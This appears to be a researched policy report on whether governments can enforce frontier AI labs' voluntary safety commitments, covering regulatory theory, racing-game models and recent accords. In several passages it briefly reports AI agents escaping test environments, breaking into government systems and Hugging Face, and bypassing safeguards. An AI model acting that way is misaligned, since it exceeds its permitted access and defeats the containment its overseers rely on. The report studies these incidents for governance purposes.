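# Can governments back up AI labs' self-regulation, and do they have the capacity?

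## What would it mean for government to back up AI labs' self-regulation?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, summarise case law and hold a conversation. With the right tools, it can also work as an agent, meaning that it carries out a long task unattended. Only a few companies train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The industry calls these companies labs, and they write most of the safety rules that govern their own models.

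That arrangement came under strain in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the episode led a deregulating White House to consider government review of new models. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. If the labs' own rules fail, the state is the only outside party that can give a lab orders, though it may or may not be able to do so competently.

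### How the labs regulate themselves

Self-regulation means that a lab or an industry writes its own rules and checks its own compliance. AI labs do this mainly through a safety framework, a published policy in which a lab names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and states what it will do if a model has them. Before a release, the lab's staff run evaluations, which are tests for those capabilities. If the results cross a threshold set in the framework, the lab should add safeguards, tighten its security or hold the model back. It then publishes a report on the model and decides how much of the evidence to include.

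In addition to this routine, labs make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a lab breaks them. Governments have often asked for these commitments. For example, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers encouraged labs to publish their safety policies before an international summit that November. In May 2024, leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

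The weak point of self-regulation is that labs define what safety means, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes. The paper still rates labs' ability to correct course as "strained", a grade short of "failing", because they do sometimes correct themselves. It adds that, as of April 2026, no institution could make a lab modify, delay or withdraw a release. That is now partly out of date. In August, European Union officials gained the power to require a provider to take a model off the market, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business press.

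The United States has relied on AI labs' promises under both President Biden and President Trump. Leading companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and that October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His administration has since opposed state AI laws and kept most of its own dealings with the labs voluntary. These include a pre-release review scheme from June 2026 and the accord, a safety pact that labs signed at the White House on 29 September. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

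### What a backstop does

A backstop is a public authority that can detect a failure of self-regulation, judge it, and compel a remedy. Suppose a lab's framework promises to release models that can plan a serious cyberattack only with certain safeguards, but the lab releases a new model after inadequate testing. To detect the failure, officials need their own tests, reports that the lab must file, or an employee willing to talk. To judge it, they need a standard to hold the lab to and enough technical confidence to disagree with the lab's scientists. To compel a remedy, they need the legal power to order the lab to fix or withdraw the model, and to penalize it for refusing.

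An authority with only the first two abilities can publish its opinion but can't make a lab act on it, which is roughly the position of a private auditor. Having only the last ability is worse, because the authority could give orders but wouldn't know which ones to give.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found gaps in Britain's arrangements at every stage. The government has no statutory right of access to models, and incident reporting is not mandatory, so detection depends on the labs' goodwill. The government has not defined an acceptable level of risk and has no independent check on the labs' safety claims, so it has little basis for judgment. It also has no power to restrict or halt a deployment.

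A government backstop differs from direct regulation, in which the state writes all the rules from the start. In American car safety, for example, a federal agency crashes cars with test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to ABC News. With a backstop, the labs write the rules, and the government steps in when the rules are inadequate or the labs don't follow them. The distinction can blur in practice, because an authority that rejects enough safety frameworks ends up dictating what goes into them.

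The word can also mean a government promise to cover a company's debts or losses. Whether taxpayers should do this for AI companies is an unrelated question.

### Persuasion with a threat behind it

The best-known statement of the theory of government backstops is *The Benign Big Gun* (1992), a chapter of Ayres and Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation*, which draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies. Ayres and Braithwaite start from the premise that businesses have mixed motives. Some firms obey the law only when it is profitable, most obey most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive can reason either way on different days. They argue that calculating firms will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a regulator who mostly punishes will spend more time in court than on inspections and will turn well-meaning managers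 against regulation.

Their solution borrows from John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side gains by cheating a cooperative opponent, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Scholz showed that under many conditions the regulator does best with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it at once, and forgiving it as soon as it complies again.

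Ayres and Braithwaite replace the single punishment with a series of escalating steps called the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is the broad base, where most enforcement happens. If it fails, the regulator can escalate to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence.

The middle steps matter because firms have little fear of a penalty they know is almost never used. Some agencies have only one serious penalty, such as taking a television station off the air, and it is too drastic to use in nearly all cases. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons and no conventional forces. A government whose only option was to switch off a model that thousands of businesses relied on would have much the same problem.

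*Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, by Braithwaite, describes a second pyramid, for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom. Enforced self-regulation comes next, in which firms write their own rules and the state enforces them. The top two levels are command regulation, first with discretionary punishment and then with automatic punishment. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025, which require labs to publish safety frameworks much like those they already had, are closest to the second level.

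Braithwaite also held that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting AI labs write their own rules. But he expected persuasion to work less well once the state gives up the severe sanctions at the top.

The evidence for that condition is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues found a cluster that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was a central bank that could take over other banks. Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the rest. A later critic, Mascini (2013), suggests in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that the idea spread partly because it appealed to practitioners' wish for professional autonomy.

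The pyramid also assumes that the regulator and the firm will deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that trying persuasion first fails against a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator will encounter only once. Labs and governments deal with each other constantly, so they fit this assumption. But a single offence may be enough to cause the harm. Once a lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and no later sanction can recall the copies. A regulator who waits for the first offence would therefore act too late to prevent a harmful release.

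Political scientists call the same logic the "shadow of hierarchy", or more loosely the shadow of law. Eckert and Héritier (2007), who studied environmental self-regulation, define it as the credible threat of legislation, executive intervention or court rulings. The threat can influence an industry before anyone carries it out. Braithwaite notes that firms will often follow their trade association's advice to cooperate, because failure would invite a political backlash and more intervention. But the threat must also be conditional on what firms do. If they expect no law however they behave, they lose little by breaking a promise, and if they think a law is coming anyway, they have little reason to spend money on private rules.

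### Three public bodies

Three government bodies come up often in this debate. One is CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

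The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, describes itself as a research organisation inside government that tests leading models before and after release. It is not a regulator, and it depends on the labs' cooperation.

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out.

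### What state capacity consists of

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. To back up self-regulation by frontier AI labs, a government needs expertise, authority, access, speed and independence. Having more of one does little to make up for lacking another.

Governments need expertise as well as legal powers and access. An authority might have every legal power and full access to a lab's servers, yet employ nobody who can design a test of whether a model helps with making a pathogen. It would then have to accept the lab's interpretation of its own results. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore argues that governments need their own evaluation practice, because the most advanced testing will always happen inside companies and regulators without comparable skills cannot audit it. The AI Office may be uncomfortably close to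 depending on labs in this way. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's powers took effect.

UK AISI has the opposite problem. Its leaders include former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, and labs give it models before release, but it lacks authority. If its staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the lab disagreed, they could warn the lab and tell ministers, but the lab could still release it. The government began to address this in October 2026, when it tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. Smith (2026) reports this with some alarm in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

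Access is the ability to see what is going on inside a lab. A regulator with skilled staff and strong powers can still miss a dangerous incident if nobody has to report it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The example is imperfect because the AI Office could not yet use its powers to demand information, but such powers help most when officials already know there is something to ask about.

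An authority can have everything else it needs and still act too slowly. If it takes a year to reach a decision, it may rule on a model that its maker has already replaced. Legislation can also cause delay. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Mythos appeared during that year. Officials then moved fairly quickly, making their first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

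Independence is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. An inspectorate could have good engineers, full access and the power to act within days, but if its director must clear each finding with a politician who has staked a career on the industry's success, outsiders can't be sure the findings are sound, even if they are. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI to report to it informally, and critics fear that White House officials could soften the centre's conclusions to suit the technology companies. Nobody quoted in the story, which ABC News carried, says they have done so, and others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

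Pressure can also come from the industry. A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees, which is usually called regulatory capture. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite considers this the normal result when the state and business deal only with each other. His remedy is to include a third party, such as a public-interest group.

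## Why might voluntary commitments fail without government behind them?

Governments would have little reason to build the capacity to back up self-regulation if labs would keep their promises anyway. The argument that they won't is based on who bears the losses when something goes wrong, and it doesn't depend on anyone at a lab being careless or dishonest.

If a lab skips a month of testing and a criminal then uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, while the lab keeps the revenue from releasing early. Even a disaster that ruined the whole industry would fall only partly on the lab that caused it. Gan (2026) calls this the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing labs. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the added danger.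 With three labs, that share is a third, and the labs don't count losses to people outside the industry at all.

A lab's caution also helps its rivals, because holding a model back for three months gives them three months to win its customers. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already described a collective action problem in which companies may each invest too little in safety even though all of them would prefer a safer industry.

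A promise might hold if rivals could check it, but mostly they can't, because a lab's newest models and test records stay inside the company. The labs therefore want a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Sometimes a lab doesn't know what its own models are doing. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

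A lab can also amend its own safety framework as soon as the framework becomes burdensome to follow. Labs have good reasons to revise these documents, since tests go out of date, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a convenient one. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contends that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

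### A game with two labs

A simple game shows how these pressures combine. Two labs each choose either to be cautious, doing all the testing they promised, or to rush. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

| | Lab B is cautious | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Lab A gains 1 by rushing, whatever Lab B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Lab B is cautious, and 2 instead of 1 if Lab B rushes. Lab B is in the same position, so both rush and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were cautious. Scholz applied this same prisoner's dilemma to a regulator and a firm. A promise to be cautious doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so both labs would still rush.

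*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how language models play such races, using a longer game of the same kind in which two companies race for at least five rounds. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round, compared with 1 for safe development, and brings a larger reward in every round whatever the rival does. Its only drawback comes later, as a growing risk that the company will lose everything it has won.

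### How large a penalty would have to be

A government can change the payoffs by punishing the lab that rushes. The lab then compares its gain of 1 with the penalty it expects:

**expected penalty = p × q × F**

Here p is the chance that the government detects the rush, q is the chance that it then acts, and F is the size of the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. Caution is the better choice only if the expected penalty, p × q × F, exceeds 1. With p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and F = 3, the expected penalty is 0.75 and both labs still rush. If better monitoring raises p to 0.8, the expected penalty rises to 1.2, and each lab does better by being cautious whatever the other does.

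Access and expertise raise p, because officials need to see the evidence and understand it. Authority and independence raise q. Expertise does too, because an agency is more likely to act on a finding its own scientists can defend. F depends mainly on what the law allows. Speed also matters, because a fine imposed three years after a lab has won the market is small compared with what the lab gained.

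Since the terms multiply, strength in one may not make up for weakness in another. A government that detects every violation but acts on only three in ten produces an expected penalty of 1 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which isn't enough. Raising the fine also has limits. If p and q are both 0.5, F would have to exceed 4, which is all a lone rusher earns. Officials may also be reluctant to impose a very large penalty, as Ayres and Braithwaite warned. If doubling F from 3 to 6 cut q from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected penalty would fall from 0.75 to 0.6.

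The formula also assumes that officials never punish the wrong lab. Suppose they make enough mistakes that a cautious lab faces an expected penalty of 0.3. The expected penalty for rushing, 1.2, is then only 0.9 higher than the penalty for caution, and both labs go back to rushing.

### What the game leaves out

Real labs interact repeatedly, so each can punish the other for rushing. Suppose each lab is cautious until its rival rushes, and then rushes forever. A lab that rushes first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Caution is the better choice if the lab values each round at least half as much as the one before. But if the rushing stays hidden for two rounds, the lab gets 4 twice, and caution is better only if it values each round at least 71% or so as much as the one before. A government could therefore help labs restrain each other just by verifying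 what they are doing, without fining anyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model. Two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At middling risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and a firm can't secure restraint just by slowing down, because the outcome depends on how its rival responds. At high risk, restraint is stable but all-out racing is not. Secrecy is most harmful at middling risk, where restraint can last only if firms reveal their internal models soon enough after building them.

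Gan estimates that one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule binding every lab would. In the main scenario, three labs race and the risk is 75%. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals slow down by less, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule held all three to the same cut, the risk would fall to 6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario and sets the strength of competition to produce an assumed racing speed. If the risk from racing were 25% instead, the common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

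One of Gan's results suggests that a government backstop would leave much of the risk in place if it enforced only safety work. When every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs race faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. Gan expects the September accord to have the same weakness, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

The two-lab game also assumes that one government can reach both players. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His argument has some support in the game, because if the expected penalty of 1.2 applies only to Lab A, Lab A stays cautious and gets 1 while Lab B rushes and gets 4. Koonin's sceptical Hoover Institution paper, *Regulating AI Development* (2026), adds that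 a lab could move abroad or release its models openly if it found supervision intolerable. He argues that banks are easier to supervise because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank.

The labs may not be able to escape the dilemma by signing a contract with each other, because antitrust law might prevent them from agreeing to a joint pause (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). They may therefore need the government's help even to restrain themselves voluntarily.

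### The case for leaving it to the labs

People who would rather leave safety to the labs argue first that the staff who built a model usually know better than any official what it can do and which tests are worth running. Even ARI, which wants binding federal standards, accepts that the labs have deep technical expertise. Labs also move faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

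Rules written too early can regulate the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. The paper also describes Adam Thierer's libertarian view that government should only enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards. Supporters of this view can point to nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept dirtier fuels in use and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Koonin doubts that mandatory release tests would work at all, because models change quickly and people use them in so many ways.

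This is a good argument for letting labs draft the technical details, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decisions, since the people who know most about a model also tend to gain most from releasing it. Koonin himself would require labs operating in the United States to keep records of their models' capabilities, test findings and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating now but to spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. They argue that governments will eventually intervene in AI with major military uses, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that hasn't prepared might then regulate harshly and badly.

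Another defence of self-regulation is that the market already punishes carelessness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's long-standing aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Reputation does seem to influence companies somewhat. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its model development, apparently without a regulator's order. But that failure was public and had an identifiable victim. Amodei now thinks that investing in safety isn't enough, and that the industry must also slow down.

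Pressure from customers is probably the most dependable of these pressures for preventing everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of a safer model. The analysis covers lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

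Customers can put much less pressure on a lab over catastrophic risks than over everyday faults. A travel agency can notice a bad chatbot within weeks and switch supplier. But a lab that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster each year will usually have the same clean record as a lab that runs none, so its customers see no reason to switch.

Lawsuits fail because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion runs that one-in-a-thousand risk, and the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion a year, but the lab's expected loss is $0.5 billion. The lab would therefore lose money on a safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion a year, even though it would prevent five times that much expected harm. Insurance could help by charging the lab in advance, but insurers generally rely on past claims to set premiums, and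 they cap what they will pay.

Investors' losses are limited in the same way, and they share in the gains from speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) treats competition for investors' money as one cause of the race, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this is a general problem. Their firms do nothing but race when risk is low, and what counts as low depends on the firms' profits, not on how many people a disaster would kill. Self-interest may therefore restrain labs when disaster looks likely, but it is poor protection against an unlikely one.

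### Do promises delay law or prepare the way for it?

Voluntary commitments could also do harm if they persuade people that law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They asked people's views on strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again. The promises they described were either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and covered either half the industry or all of it.

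Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than what they promised. In simulations based on the experiments, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when there was no self-regulation, in 16% when the whole industry made a shallow promise, and in 4% when it made a deep one (Malhotra 2019). A long list of signatures on an AI pledge should therefore be a worry, because even a weak pledge could head off regulation if enough companies sign it. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the September accord, which carries no penalties.

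In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), however, announcements of new corporate practices could instead increase public support for a law requiring them, depending on people's politics. This may be because the announcements alert people to the problem. In the theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. None of this work is about AI, and support for a law in a survey doesn't necessarily lead legislators to vote for it.

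The more hopeful view is that voluntary commitments can develop into laws. Labs try out a practice, learn what works and give legislators something definite to require. For example, labs first published safety frameworks voluntarily, and California and New York then made publication compulsory. Some commitments are made with legislation in mind. Gan points out that the September accord leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists principles for legislation alongside the steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

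So far, though, American states have mostly copied the duty to publish. ARI complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Labs can also support regulation in general while opposing particular bills. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what they say in public. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

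Some laws followed the labs' promises, but that doesn't show the promises led to them, because nobody can know what legislatures would have done if the labs had promised nothing. A commitment is more likely to lead to law if it is specific enough to copy into a statute and the company that made it doesn't lobby against the bill.

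## How have the labs' voluntary commitments held up?

Between July 2023 and September 2026, the leading labs made three main sets of safety promises to governments, two at the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul. They have kept some promises and broken others, but for many, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the promise was kept.

### The 2023 White House commitments

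In May 2023 President Biden called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for AI's risks. In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more firms joined in September, and Apple in 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to test their models for flaws before release, with outside help, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft, encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They would also publish reports on what their models could do and shouldn't do, research social risks such as bias, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate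 change. The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress has still not passed such regulation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 companies. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looks for evidence of each in what the companies have published. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

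These scores measure what companies disclosed, not how they behaved. As the paper acknowledges, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could honor the other seven privately and still score badly. Some companies may also not be free to reveal what they have told governments. The problem is worst for security, where the 11 zeros are weak evidence of poor practice because a sensible company won't publish details that could help someone steal its model weights.

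A high score is also weak evidence of good conduct. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face about a year after the study gave OpenAI the highest score. The more solid finding is that the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised two years earlier.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. Signatories agreed to publish these safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

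The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest of these to check, and keeping it required only a document. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with published frameworks in September 2024. By late 2025 there were twelve, so the commitment probably did some good, although a few of those companies might have published anyway. The other eight of the 20 signatories had still published nothing nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

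The documents that did appear were mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so a new industry's low scores are not surprising. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Most labs could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

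The grades apply to documents, so a lab with a vague framework may still behave carefully. But Stelling and colleagues found the wording so loose that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. A government that wanted to hold labs to these frameworks would often have nothing definite to enforce.

When somebody alleges a breach, the dispute tends to go unresolved. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety details only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. No institution was responsible for deciding who was right, and Google faced no penalty.

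### How labs have rewritten their frameworks

A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous capability, including persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. It said it would handle the risk by restricting political campaigning in its terms of service and by investigating misuse.

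Fortune (2025) found experts divided on the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable because persuasion is difficult to test before release. Both could be right. A risk that is hard to test for in advance makes a poor threshold, but OpenAI gave up a check before release and kept only remedies that work afterward.

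The same revision made some of OpenAI's safeguards depend on how careful its rivals are. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the rival.

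Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. In the third version, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk.

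Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* magazine that the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic may well be right, but it was also admitting that it could not keep its most demanding promise while competing with other labs.

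One revision that tightened the rules came in September 2025, when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks. Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, which is much the same risk. Both labs were free to make these opposite choices.

### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

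The document consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four steps:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that hack into systems or get into them in unintended ways.
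2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. But the third step goes further than the outside testing promised in 2023, because an auditor checks whether the company's own controls would have caught the flaws that a tester looks for in a model.

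Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The text leaves room to turn the four steps into law over time, which might have given the companies a reason to comply. But NPR reports that Trump promised on the same day not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI, so they had little reason to expect such a law.

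Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The last column of the table below adds what an outsider would need to check each one.

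| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company's word, or an employee's |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A copy of the standards |
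| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check that the company is keeping to the accord | The minutes, or the company's word |

The dates make the accord stronger, because until December companies had no deadlines to miss. But the promises remain voluntary, and the last is weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

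The labs have also made new promises elsewhere. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the nonprofit Ditchley Foundation drafted them. The principles commit the signatories to "a human-centred approach", which is much harder to check than a deadline for hiring an auditor.

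### Who would notice a breach, and what would follow?

The task force could probably spot a missed deadline by asking the six companies at their next meeting, but it would have more trouble spotting a failure of the controls. Suppose a company's internal team finds that a new model keeps getting out of its test environment, and the executives release it anyway. The team, the auditor and the board committee might all know. But under the accord their reports go to the board, and none of the four steps involves sending them to the government or the public.

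Outsiders might then depend on a whistleblower or a leak. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives pressed for faster testing, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord's second step is meant to keep such warnings from being ignored, by giving an internal team real authority. But OpenAI staff had already raised the problem internally, so a team that reports only inside the company may not be enough.

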